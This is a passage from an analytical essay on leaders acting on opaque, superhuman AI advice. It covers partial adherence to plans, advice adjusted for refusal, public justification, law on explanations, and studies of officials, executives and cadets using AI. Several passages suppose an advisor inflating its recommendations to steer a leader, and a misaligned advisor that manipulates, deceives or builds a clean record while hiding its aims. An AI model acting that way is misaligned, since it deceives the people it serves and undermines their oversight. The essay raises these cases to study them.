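| 95% | 77% | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| 90% | 59% | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| 80% | 33% | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| 70% | 17% | −1.6 | 2.8 |

At 80% adherence, the independent steps keep 80% of their value and the linked plan keeps 6%. Longer plans need higher adherence. With the same gain and loss, a ten-step plan needs 88% adherence per step to break even. The World Health Organization puts patients' long-term adherence to treatment for chronic illness as low as 50%. At that rate, the government would complete all five steps about 3% of the time.

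The calculation assumes that the government drops steps independently. If it instead accepted 80% of plans whole and refused the rest whole, the average would be 8 points, because a refused plan scores zero. But suppose it always carries out four of the steps and carries out the fifth, which is alarming and counterintuitive, only 20% of the time. Average adherence is then 84%, yet the plan loses 1.2 points on average, which is worse than following each step independently 80% of the time.

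A leader who expects the government to carry out only part of the plan should refuse it at the start. The refusal might look like distrust of the advisor, even though the leader doubts only that the government will carry out the whole plan.

### Advice that allows for refusal

A good advisor could expect some of its advice to go unheeded and recommend something else. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, set out how. Their model is a Markov decision process, a standard way of describing a series of decisions in which each choice brings some reward and affects what situation comes next. The person has a baseline policy, which is what they would do without advice. The advisor recommends another policy. An adherence parameter θ, between 0 and 1, determines what happens:

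actual policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × baseline policy

One can read θ as the probability that the person follows the advice at each decision. In the model, the advisor does not need to know why the person sometimes refuses.

Their simplest example can describe a doctor who always prescribes a familiar treatment. A new treatment is slightly better if the doctor follows it up correctly, but the doctor's usual follow-up would be disastrous. With one choice of their numbers, the familiar treatment is worth 0.50 and the new one, correctly managed, 0.55. If the doctor follows each recommendation 80% of the time, 64% of patients get the new treatment with the right follow-up, 16% get it with the wrong one and 20% get the familiar treatment. The average result is 0.38, well below the 0.50 the doctor achieved without advice. The new treatment is worth recommending only if the doctor follows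 each recommendation more than 95% of the time.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any adherence strictly between 0 and 100%, there are problems in which recommending the ideal policy does arbitrarily worse than the baseline. Advice that takes adherence into account never does worse than the baseline, since the advisor can always recommend what the person would have done anyway. Its results also never get worse as adherence rises. The best advice is the ideal policy when adherence is high enough and the baseline when it is low enough. If the decisions are independent of one another, the advisor has no reason to adjust for adherence.

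Typical losses are much smaller than the worst case. The researchers simulated a machine that wears out and whose operator never repairs it without advice. Recommending the ideal repair policy gave results up to 13.34% worse than the adjusted advice, and the ideal policy was the best advice only when adherence was at least 88%. In a simulated medical problem, the largest loss was 6.52% when the baseline was always a low dose, 0.97% when it was always a medium dose, and almost nothing when it was always a high dose. An advisor therefore needs to know what its client does without advice as well as how often the client follows it.

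Some field evidence supports adjusting advice that people are likely to reject. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a study of Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm tells workers which box to use for each order. Researchers changed the recommendations for orders where workers seemed more likely than not to overrule the algorithm. Refusals fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. But choosing a box is a small, separate decision, so the study doesn't show how well adjustment protects a long plan.

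### Chess engines with weak partners

Chess allows a more demanding test, because a strong move can leave a weak player in a position they can't handle. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) built engines to share a game with a much weaker partner, a version of Maia that imitates players in roughly the bottom fifth of an online chess site. They compared these engines with Leela, a superhuman engine, in two kinds of team game.

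In the "tag team" game, a coin toss before each move decides whether the strong or the weak partner makes it, and the partners can't consult. In "hand and brain", the strong partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner chooses the move. The strong partner's role in this game is closer to that of an advisor that can only recommend. One of the new engines searched ahead using Maia's predictions of human-like moves for every player. Another averaged the results over the possible coin tosses in tag team, or over the moves its partner might choose in hand and brain. A third was a version of Leela retrained on team games.

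All three beat Leela when both sides had a Maia partner. The best tag-team engine scored about 66%, counting a draw as half a win, but only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess, with no partners. The best hand-and-brain engine scored about 60% with partners and 0.5% without, so it was a better partner for a weak player than Leela even though it almost never beat Leela alone. Weakness alone did not explain this, since Maia did badly when it took the strong partner's place.

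The best tag-team engine's own moves were slightly worse than Leela's, lowering its team's winning chances by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But its partner's moves lowered them by 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner. The engine therefore gained four times as much from the difference between the partners as it lost on its own moves. Part of that gain came from setting problems for the weak player on the other side rather than from helping its own partner.

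This resembles the "uncharted waters" effect, in which players who had followed an engine's best move did worse on the moves after it. An advisor to a prime minister might likewise prefer a duller plan that the cabinet could manage alone if it stopped taking advice halfway through. Hamade and colleagues had an advantage the advisor would lack, because their engines' partner, Maia, is a program. The engines could consult an exact model of how Maia would play and play thousands of games with it.

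### Separable, staged and robust plans

Much of what a government does is separable, meaning the value of one part does not depend on the others. A better rule for hospital waiting lists helps patients whether or not the government also changes the fishing quotas. Schwarz explains in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* that the theorem's warning does not apply if both the value of the parts and the limits on combining them are separable. The theorem also concerns the ratios between quantities, so it does not show that every quantity in the second best differs from its ideal level. In public finance, *Separability and public finance*, by Laroque and Gauthier, sets out conditions under which the ideal rules remain correct even though the ideal itself is out of reach.

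A leader who cannot follow the advisor's reasoning may be unable to tell which parts are separable. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that governments with too little information to work out the second-best policy should follow the ideal rules wherever they can. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, objected that the effect of any one change depends on the circumstances. A prime minister has an easier option than Ng's governments and can ask the advisor what would happen if the cabinet dropped the broadcast. The answer will be as hard to verify as the plan, but a leader who trusts the advisor enough to attempt four steps has some reason to trust its answer about the fifth.

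The order of the steps can also limit the damage. In the example where the government always carries out four steps and refuses the fifth 80% of the time, the plan loses 1.2 points on average. If the fifth step came first, and the government could abandon the plan without loss when it refused, the plan would gain 2 points on average. The advisor could ask the prime minister to make the broadcast before any brigade moves, so that the army would still be on the frontier if the prime minister lost heart. This does not work when the alarming step depends on the others, or when announcing a move gives an enemy time to exploit it.

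The advisor might instead recommend a more robust plan, which gains 7 points if the government completes it and 1 if it doesn't. At 80% adherence per step, this plan gains about 3 points on average, compared with 0.6 for the ideal plan. The ideal plan is better only above 91% adherence per step. Adjusting the advice therefore prevents partial adoption from doing harm, but the government gets only about 3 of the 10 points that full trust would have brought.

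To choose between these plans, the advisor must forecast what the government will drop. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that an advisor unsure of θ can protect itself against the worst case by using the lowest plausible value, which is easier to estimate than the true one. But this can lead to a worse result when adherence is higher than assumed. If the advisor assumes 80% adherence and recommends the robust plan when true adherence is 95%, the government gets about 5.6 points instead of 6.8.

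A single adherence level may also be too crude, because leaders are more likely to refuse strange steps. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet extend their model to adherence that varies with the situation and the recommendation, but these rates would be hard to learn, because when the advisor recommends what the leader already planned to do, nobody can tell whether the leader was following the advice. If the advisor knows only that the leader will accept at most a certain number of changes, even approximating the worst possible result can be computationally intractable. The leader's trust may also rise or fall as the plan proceeds.

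### Steering the client

An advisor that plans around refusals is no longer just reporting what it thinks best. It chooses its words for their effect on what the leader does. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, model an advisor that knows how its client combines advice with their own opinion. If the client gives the advice a weight w, the advisor can bring the final decision to its target by recommending

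target + ((1 − w) / w) × (target − client's own view)

Suppose the leader wants 40 battalions on the frontier, the right number is 60, and the leader will move halfway towards any advice. The advisor should say 80. The leader then settles on 60 and is better off, though the advisor gave a figure it did not believe. But if the leader has come to trust the advisor and accepts all 80, the country will have 20 battalions too many.

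Liu and Sinchaisri also consider a client who may ask a second AI. An advisor that can predict the second AI's answer will shift its own recommendation the other way. If it can't predict whether the client will ask, there is generally no single recommendation that is right in both cases. In an online experiment, 69 people used advice from various sources to forecast figures for a city government. Shifting one AI's advice to offset another's error made the final forecasts more accurate on average than unadjusted advice did, though some error remained.

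The target in the formula can be the truth or whatever the advisor wants. An advisor that wanted 70 battalions would say 100, and the leader would end up with ten more than the country needs. A misaligned advisor could manipulate a stubborn leader with the same skill that a loyal advisor uses to compensate for the stubbornness. A leader who noticed the exaggeration would start to correct for it, as in the cheap-talk example.

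The advisor could disclose the adjustment by giving the prime minister both the ideal plan and the adjusted one, with an estimate of how likely the government is to drop each step. The prime minister would then know what would be lost by refusing a step. But the estimate could itself change the decision. A prime minister who reads that the advisor expects them to lose their nerve before the broadcast may go on television to prove the advisor wrong, and the advisor may have included the estimate to produce that reaction.

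## Decisions that must be publicly justified

Suppose the prime minister trusts the advisor completely and decides to carry out all five steps of its plan. One step is the television broadcast, in which the prime minister has to tell the country why its armour is leaving the frontier. Parliament and the allies who expected the brigades to stay will want an answer the same night. Public justification means defending a decision with reasons that those subject to it can examine and could accept. A prime minister whose main reason is trust in the advisor may have no such defence, and may reject advice they privately believe.

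### Rawls and public reason

The American philosopher John Rawls gave the idea its best-known form in *Political Liberalism* (1993). Citizens of a free society will always disagree about religion and how to live, yet the state makes all of them obey the same laws. Rawls argued that political power is legitimate only if it follows a constitution whose essentials all citizens could reasonably be expected to endorse. On the most basic political questions, officials must therefore justify their decisions to the public with reasons that don't depend on one creed or philosophy, which Rawls called public reason.

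Rawls was concerned with appeals to scripture, but his rules of public reason also exclude some expert reasoning. They allow appeals to common sense and to uncontroversial conclusions of science, but not to elaborate economic theories that are in dispute. A forecast that the general staff cannot follow and three senior officials reject is hardly an uncontroversial conclusion of science.

Rawls applied the requirement only to constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice, so it probably doesn't cover where to position two brigades. Jonathan Quong, in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), extends it to political decisions in general, wherever possible. Gerald Gaus, in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), relaxes it by allowing citizens to have different reasons for accepting a law, as long as each has a sufficient reason.

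### From rule by experts to rule by algorithm

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher applied these worries to algorithms. He started from David Estlund's argument against rule by experts, which accepts that some people may know better than others what the state should do but denies that this gives them the right to rule. Estlund answers the expert with "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Danaher argued that people cannot take a meaningful part in a decision if they cannot follow how it was made, so relying on opaque algorithms can make government less legitimate even while its results improve. He doubted that the remedies he considered, including human review of the algorithms, would be enough.

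A superhuman advisor can only make recommendations, and an elected prime minister decides. But Danaher's worry applies again if the prime minister always follows its recommendations.

Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) argues that people need to know the rules institutions apply to them, and why a decision went as it did, so that they can plan their lives and contest mistakes. Vredenburgh calls this informed self-advocacy. It is a strong argument for explaining a refused loan or a rejected job application, but it gives less help to voters who live near the frontier, because correcting their own files would not change where the brigades go.

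Seth Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024) fits the prime minister's case better. Lazar thinks the powerful owe explanations to the whole political community, including people whom a particular decision does not affect. These explanations must cover the computational tools behind decisions, so that reasonably competent members of the community can work out whether power is being used legitimately and with proper authority. That may be easier to provide than proof that the advice is right. Parliament could learn who consulted the advisor, what they asked, how they had tested it and who made the final choice, without learning why withdrawing the brigades would keep the peace.

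### The argument and its premises

The case against acting on opaque advice can be put in three premises:

1. A decision is legitimate only if those subject to it can assess the reasons for it.
2. "The advisor recommended it" is not a reason they can assess.
3. The advisor's real grounds cannot be given to them in a form they can assess.

If all three are true, a leader who acts on opaque advice acts illegitimately, even if the advice is excellent.

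The first premise is too strong. English and American juries convict people of murder without giving reasons. Most people accept the verdicts because they can assess the procedure, in which randomly chosen citizens hear the evidence in public and a judge instructs them on the law. The European Court of Human Rights similarly held in *Taxquet v Belgium* (2010) that juries don't have to give reasons, but that the accused must be able to understand the verdict from the rest of the proceedings. Voters also elect leaders partly so that someone can decide quickly on information that voters will never see. These examples are consistent with a weaker premise, that people or their representatives must be able to assess either the reasons for a decision or the procedure that produced it.

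A better objection to the second premise is that a proven record is itself a public reason. Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine has long worked this way. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Regulators approve medicines mainly because trials show that they work, and patients who could not describe a drug's mechanism can understand that more people recovered with it than without it. Officials likewise evacuate a coast because of a storm forecast that few residents could reproduce. If the storm misses, they can defend the decision by citing the forecasters' record, which anyone can check against past weather.

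Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, in *Why Deliberative Democracy?* (2004), allow citizens to rely on experts under two conditions. The experts must describe the basis for their conclusions in terms that citizens can understand, and citizens must have some independent reason to trust them, such as a record of reliable judgement. The advisor could meet the second condition without meeting the first.

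Suppose the advisor had published 200 forecasts on foreign affairs that each gave an event a 10% chance. If its probabilities were accurate, about 20 of the events should have happened, and luck would typically move the total by about four. If 22 happened, voters would have a good reason to take its next 10% forecast seriously. The prime minister could then tell them that the advisor puts the chance of invasion at 10% if the brigades leave and 40% if they stay. After the withdrawal, nobody could check the second figure, but the advisor's record of forecasting the results of actions that governments did take would be some evidence for it.

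The prime minister would still have to defend the choice. A voter could accept both figures and object that a country without armoured forces on its frontier would lose far more if the invasion came. Nobody can determine from a record of accurate forecasts how much security a country should risk for a better chance of peace. A leader can answer for that judgement personally, as ministers do when they order an evacuation on the basis of a weather forecast.

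So the second premise fails where the advisor has a long public record on similar questions and people agree about what counts as success. In the prime minister's case, most of the record is routine, perhaps twelve of the tested recommendations were counterintuitive, and the officials who judged them work for the government that wants to be believed. The record is also weaker evidence than a drug trial, which gives the same pill to thousands of patients with the same illness. And unlike a pill, an advisor can have aims of its own, so a misaligned one could keep a clean record while waiting for a chance to pursue them.

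The third premise is true of opaque advice by definition, but it matters less than it seems to. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. Chemists accepted the structure because of the evidence for it, without having to examine the dream. Philosophers of science distinguish how someone discovers a claim from what justifies it. If the staff could use facts that parliament can check to build a sufficient case for withdrawal, how the advisor reached its recommendation would not matter.

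The argument therefore applies only to advice that has no relevant public record and no independent case to support it. That still includes much of the advice that is most valuable according to the erosion argument.

### What the law requires

The United States has long required officials to give reasons. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, courts can set aside a federal agency's action if it is arbitrary. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the repeal of a rule that cars must have airbags or automatic seat belts, because the agency had not adequately explained the repeal. An agency has to connect the facts it found to the choice it made. If it wrote only that an AI had recommended the repeal, it would almost certainly lose. It would have a better chance if it explained why it relied on a well-tested model, since judges defer most to agencies on scientific predictions within their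 expertise.

In Europe's leading case on automated decisions, an Austrian phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the EU Court of Justice's summary of its judgment, says the customer is entitled to a description of the procedure and principles "actually applied", clear enough to show how Dun & Bradstreet used the customer's data. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because few people could understand it, but telling the customer how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must show it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

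Showing how different facts would have changed the result is promising for opaque systems, because it doesn't require explaining how they work. The prime minister could ask the advisor what it would recommend if the grain contracts had gone ahead. But parliament would have to trust the advisor's answer unless the staff could rerun the advisor with the altered facts.

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that covers decisions people make with AI as well as fully automated ones. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, lets anyone significantly affected by a decision demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision relied on one of the high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the privacy think tank FPF, lists employment, education,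 law enforcement, migration, essential services and justice among the areas covered by the annex.

Article 86 formally applied from 2 August 2026, along with most of the Act. But in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules that classify the listed systems as high-risk, and the duties attached to them, to 2 December 2027. The amending text from the Council of the EU (2026) does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so a claimant might argue that the right already has effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes the view that the right will have practical effect only from the later date. Systems already in use by then will mostly fall outside the Act until someone significantly changes their design, though public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

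| Duty | Decisions it reaches | What officials or companies must explain |
|---|---|---|
| US Administrative Procedure Act | Rules and rulings by federal agencies | How the facts led to the choice |
| EU data protection law | Automated decisions about a person | How the system used the person's data |
| Article 86 of the AI Act | Decisions about a person that rely on listed high-risk AI | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision |

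None of these would apply to the withdrawal of the brigades. The AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the other European right concerns personal data. In the United States, the president is not an agency under the 1946 Act, which also exempts military and foreign affairs from its rulemaking procedure. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to explain to Congress within 48 hours why troops have gone into hostilities, but not why they have pulled back from a frontier. The law may therefore require a fuller explanation from a bank for refusing a small loan than from a government for abandoning a border. The constraints on a leader acting on unexplained strategic advice are mostly political.

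### "I asked Gemini"

In October 2026 South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, tried to defend a decision by publishing an AI's answers. Lee wanted the heads of two new agencies, one that investigates serious crimes and one that prosecutes, to attend cabinet meetings. By custom the heads of such bodies stayed away, since they might have to investigate the president or his ministers. The head of the Serious Crimes Investigation Agency attended one on 20 October, and the opposition objected that this would undermine the agency's independence.

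The next day Lee posted answers from Google's AI assistant on X under the heading "I asked Gemini". *President uses Gemini to defend plans to invite prosecution chiefs* (Son, 2026) reports that the post called the objection sophistry and cited the constitution and the Government Organization Act, which makes the president responsible for supervising the heads of central agencies.

Opponents also consulted Gemini. *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) reports that one lawmaker told a parliamentary audit that, according to Gemini, regular attendance was inappropriate. Another, Na Kyung-won, shared a Gemini answer that presidential supervision could threaten the investigators' neutrality, and accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". The leader of the main opposition party asked Gemini about Lee's own criminal trials, which had stopped when he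 took office, and reported its answer that they should resume. Kim Min-ji (2026) reports in iNews24 (in Korean) that Lee Ki-in, who heads a smaller party, asked whether the president's only grounds were that "Gemini said so".

The president replied that he had already known the answer and had cited Gemini to show that his critics' facts and logic were wrong. His spokesman said he "only checked facts on laws with the AI" and had not asked it how to govern.

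The conflicting answers may all have been reasonable, because the politicians had asked different questions. Lee asked about the president's legal powers, while his opponents asked whether using them would damage confidence in the investigators. In *Stop saying these things about AI*, Lim (2026) criticizes Lee for treating the two questions as one and using a chatbot's answer to end the debate. Lim argues that a plausible answer is not necessarily a justified one, and that legitimacy comes from reasons the public can examine.

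The president's office had a fair defence on the legal question. Anyone can read the Government Organization Act, so Gemini was only a quick way to find a reason that didn't depend on Gemini. Joanna Bryson, a researcher on AI and its governance, gives a similar test in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (2026). She thinks people should always say where their knowledge comes from so that others can check the sources, but warns that the sources a chatbot names may not be what produced its answer.

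Opaque advice fails that test. If the prime minister announced "I asked the advisor", nobody would have a statute to look up, and the opposition could not consult the advisor unless the government gave it access. The prime minister's most convincing option might be to let the opposition leader question the advisor in private, with the same secret information. If the advisor gave the same recommendation however the opposition leader framed the problem, the government could answer the charge that it had asked a biased question, although a misaligned advisor might deceive both leaders.

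### Secrecy

Lee drew ridicule for showing how he used AI. US President Donald Trump has avoided that problem. When asked about his own use in September 2026, he said that he used AI but did not want to say how (Han, 2026, *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*). A leader may conclude from these cases that it is safer to consult the advisor and keep quiet about it.

The reason for a decision may also have to stay secret. The prime minister's broadcast is meant to help the neighbour's moderate officers argue for standing down. If the prime minister explained this to voters, the neighbour's hardliners would hear it too and could accuse the moderates of helping the enemy. Even a leader who fully understood the plan could not give the real reason without undermining the plan.

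John F. Kennedy faced a similar problem in the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 his brother Robert privately assured the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey within months, and they were gone by the following April. Officials said, truthfully, that the missiles were obsolete and that submarines would replace them, but they denied that there had been a deal. The deal helped to end the crisis. However, McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, admitted in *Danger and Survival* (1988) that keeping it secret had misled colleagues, allies and successors into thinking that standing firm had been enough.

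Thompson argued in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) that a democracy can keep a policy secret only if it has openly justified keeping secrets of that kind. Parliament might agree in advance that a small cross-party committee would hear the real reasons for military decisions and that the government would publish them after ten years. This works well for intelligence, where the committee can understand what it hears. With opaque advice, the committee would understand the reasons no better than the general staff did, but it could at least check the advisor's record and confirm that the government had asked the advisor honest questions.

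### Reasons supplied afterwards

The easiest way round the problem is to have the advisor write the speech. It could probably produce a defence of the withdrawal that parliament would accept, even if the defence had nothing to do with why the advisor recommended withdrawing.

Such a defence would count as a justification if its reasons are true, complete enough and sufficient on their own. It does not matter that someone thought of them later, just as it did not matter for benzene. Rawls allowed citizens to argue from their religion as long as they supplied proper public reasons in due course, but he also required officials to believe sincerely that the reasons they gave were sufficient. One test is whether the prime minister would have withdrawn the brigades for the stated reasons without the advisor's recommendation. The general staff read forty pages of reasons and still could not see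 why the brigades should go, so a prime minister who presented those pages as the grounds for the decision would be misleading the country.

Gaus's version of public reason leaves more room for such advice, because it allows citizens to accept a policy for different reasons. An advisor recommending that an army withdraw behind a river could tell taxpayers that this would save money, pacifists that it would be a peaceful gesture, and soldiers that the new line would be stronger. None of these would have to be the advisor's own reason, but each would have to be a good reason for the people who received it, not just one that persuaded them.

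A convincing speech would also be poor evidence that the decision was right, because the advisor could probably write one for a bad proposal too. Parliament could test this by asking for an equally careful speech in favour of keeping the brigades where they are. If members found both speeches convincing, they should give little weight to either.

Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), American courts have judged an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave when it acted, and its lawyers cannot offer better ones later in court. The Supreme Court went further in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The commerce secretary had said that the census needed a citizenship question to help enforce voting rights. The evidence showed that he had wanted the question much earlier and that his department had prompted the request for it that he then relied on. By five votes to four, the court found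 the explanation contrived and sent the decision back to the department. It accepted that officials can also have unstated reasons, so a decision might survive review if the agency had a sufficient public reason and also trusted an AI's advice.

Such cases depend on documents that reveal the real reason, and with opaque advice there may be no such document. Software can generate explanations of a complex system's individual decisions, but *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) finds that nobody can deduce anything definite from them without further assurances about the system. It also doubts that they are fit for regulation. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about credit scoring and proposes that the law should ask for "justifiable" AI.

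### Delegation

Governments already hand some decisions to people whose reasoning most voters cannot follow. Since 1997 the Bank of England has set interest rates. The government sets the inflation target, and the governor must write an open letter when inflation misses it by more than one percentage point. Ministers defend this arrangement without having to defend each change in rates, and voters can judge it by whether inflation stays near the target.

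In *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), Rawls described a two-stage justification in which a general practice needs reasons of its own, while a single act needs only to follow the practice. Parliament could authorise the government to follow the advisor on the placing of air defences, for example, after a trial period with published results. An officer who moved a battery on its advice could then justify the move by citing the rule. A panel of experts could administer the arrangement, but if its members could not assess the advice either, they would add little beyond their reputations.

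This is much less promising for the brigades. Parliament would have to agree in advance that the government may abandon a frontier whenever the advisor recommends it, without the repeated results that make people trust a central bank. If the neighbour learned of the rule, it would also know to deceive the advisor.

### Governments that owe fewer reasons

A dictator who trusted the advice could withdraw the brigades without explaining why. Whether that is an advantage depends on how often the advice is bad, because having to give reasons blocks bad decisions as well as good ones. Suppose a counterintuitive recommendation gains 20 points if it is good and loses 100 if it is bad. A dictator follows every one. A democratic government follows only those it can justify, which are 40% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones.

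| Share of recommendations that are bad | Dictator's average gain | Democracy's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.0 | 7.1 |
| 10% | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| 20% | −4.0 | 4.4 |

The dictator does better than the democracy if fewer than about 12% of the recommendations are bad, and the gap widens as the advisor improves. The democracy is protected only because the advisor is better at justifying good advice than bad. If the advisor wrote equally persuasive speeches for both, the democracy would carry out 40% of the good recommendations and 40% of the bad ones. That would reduce its average gain from 7.1 points to 5.6 when 5% of the recommendations are bad.

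Some historical evidence suggests that having to persuade people improves decisions. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found in *Democracies at War* (2002) that democracies won more than nine in ten of the wars they started, compared with about six in ten for dictatorships. They attributed this partly to elected leaders' need for public consent, which makes them choose wars more carefully. Michael Desch disputed the finding, arguing that it depends on which wars one counts and that the type of government hardly matters. Even if the finding holds, it concerns wars that people could argue about. Public debate may be much worse at sorting good advice from bad when nobody taking part understands the advice.

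Real dictators would not follow every recommendation either. They rarely have to explain themselves to the public, but they need generals who will carry out a baffling order without suspecting treason or planning a coup. Stalin did not have to justify his decisions to anyone in 1941, and he still rejected the best intelligence he had. Fear had also taught some of his officials to alter their reports, and an advisor that relied on such reports would give worse advice. Elected leaders have more freedom in war and diplomacy than in almost anything else they do, so democracies and dictatorships may differ least on the decisions where a superhuman advisor could matter most.

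## How leaders use AI advice today, and the pressure from rivals

Nobody has yet recorded a head of government facing a choice like the one about the brigades. But ministers already consult chatbots, armies use AI to find targets, and researchers have tested how officers and executives respond to AI advice. These people hold command or are training for it, so they resemble the prime minister more than most participants in advice experiments do. Little of the advice they received was superhuman, though, and they could check some of it.

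### Ministers and executives

Ministers seldom disclose what they ask AI, but AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* collects some of what is known. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots, particularly Claude, to structure his thoughts. He dictates an idea, asks for two or three more, reflects and tries again, usually four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. In Britain, New Scientist obtained seven questions that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had asked ChatGPT, including which podcasts he should appear on.

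These ministers mostly used AI in private to develop their own ideas, whereas South Korea's president published Gemini's answers to defend a decision. Neither minister is known to have faced a recommendation he disliked. AlgorithmWatch also mentions the American tariffs of April 2025, which matched a formula that several chatbots gave when people asked how to solve trade deficits. The chatbots' answers included a warning that the formula was extremely simplistic. Nobody has proved that officials took the formula from a chatbot, but if they did, they followed the recommendation despite the warning.

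Warnings can also disappear when everyone does a competent job. Richard Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, describes an analyst who writes a careful assessment, an AI that summarises it, a manager who turns the summary into a briefing and an executive who approves the result. The assumptions and doubts in the original may not reach the executive. Hill offers a theory and no data, but the effect could be large. If each of four steps has an 80% chance of preserving a particular warning, the executive will see it only 41% of the time. A prime minister might approve the withdrawal without reading that it depends on the guns behind the river.

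Executives and managers are about twice as likely as other employees to say they trust AI more than their own judgement. In August 2026 Charter, a workplace research company, surveyed 5,002 American office workers who use AI at work. Peck (2026), in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, reports that 32.8% of the 503 executives said this, compared with 34.8% of managers and 16.3% of employees who manage nobody. The survey did not test whether executives follow AI when it contradicts them on something important. Brian Elliott, who co-wrote the report, thinks AI appeals to executives who want to look well informed quickly. Executives may also ask it broad questions, which it answers better than the specific ones their staff face.

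In one experiment, AI advice seems to have made executives more confident without making them more accurate. For *Research*, an article in Harvard Business Review, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. Those who then consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and their forecasts improved. The rise in confidence is a more reliable finding than the difference in accuracy, which depends heavily on the movement of a single share price. A sharp rise in that price would have favoured the optimistic forecasts.

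*Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026) reports the same concern from people who have made economic policy. They were replying to the Harvard economist Jason Furman, who had discussed what AI can do in policymaking.

### Experts in a crisis over Taiwan

In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy institute, ran an exercise about an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan with specialists in technology and the region. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes how the participants reacted when offered an AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain the likely consequences. They immediately wanted to know more about the system and why it recommended what it did, and to compare its proposals with the views of the human experts in the room. The AI became "just another voice in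 the process", and the participants did not trust it automatically. Chivvis and Kavanagh concluded that AI might slow decisions down, because leaders would spend time questioning its output.

The group also had the opposite worry, that an analyst might hesitate to challenge the system if officials thought it was all-knowing. One participant compared this to having Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, at the table. A government might question a new advisor closely at first, then stop challenging it once the advisor had been right for several years. The prime minister would then have lost the general staff's independent judgement, which is most useful when the advisor makes a rare mistake.

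The workshop was a discussion among experts, not an experiment. The participants knew that no war would follow, and nobody could score their decisions, so the workshop is better evidence of what such people would ask for than of what they would do with thirty-six hours left.

Chivvis and Kavanagh also point out that an AI may reflect the assumptions of the department that builds it, and that the defence department can afford the best one. A foreign minister might therefore suspect that the advisor's recommendation merely repeats the generals' opinion. That suspicion would be weaker in the brigades example, since the generals oppose the advice.

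Participants also found it hard to interpret China's moves when the scenario included intelligence that China had let an AI make decisions without a human. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect leaders to see an aggressive move by such a system as deliberate, even if it results from a malfunction. They cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which people were more willing to retaliate when an adversary's AI-enabled weapon had killed Americans by accident than when only a human operator was involved. Similarly, if the neighbour's generals knew that a superhuman strategist had recommended withdrawing the brigades, they might mistake a sincere gesture for a trap.

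### Cadets and soldiers

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they had ten more in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether each recommendation was right.

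| Share of easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less likely than the public to follow bad advice but just as reluctant to accept good advice. The first conclusion is fairly well supported. They estimate that cadets followed the AI 8.3% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences in practice scores and background.

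The second conclusion is doubtful. The paper describes these as rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but there are too many of them. The cadets' 516 rounds nearly match the number expected from all their easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44% ≈ 519), so they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right and had no reason to switch. Since the AI was right only about half the time, 44% is also close to the highest figure possible. The cadets probably refused good advice far less often than the table suggests.

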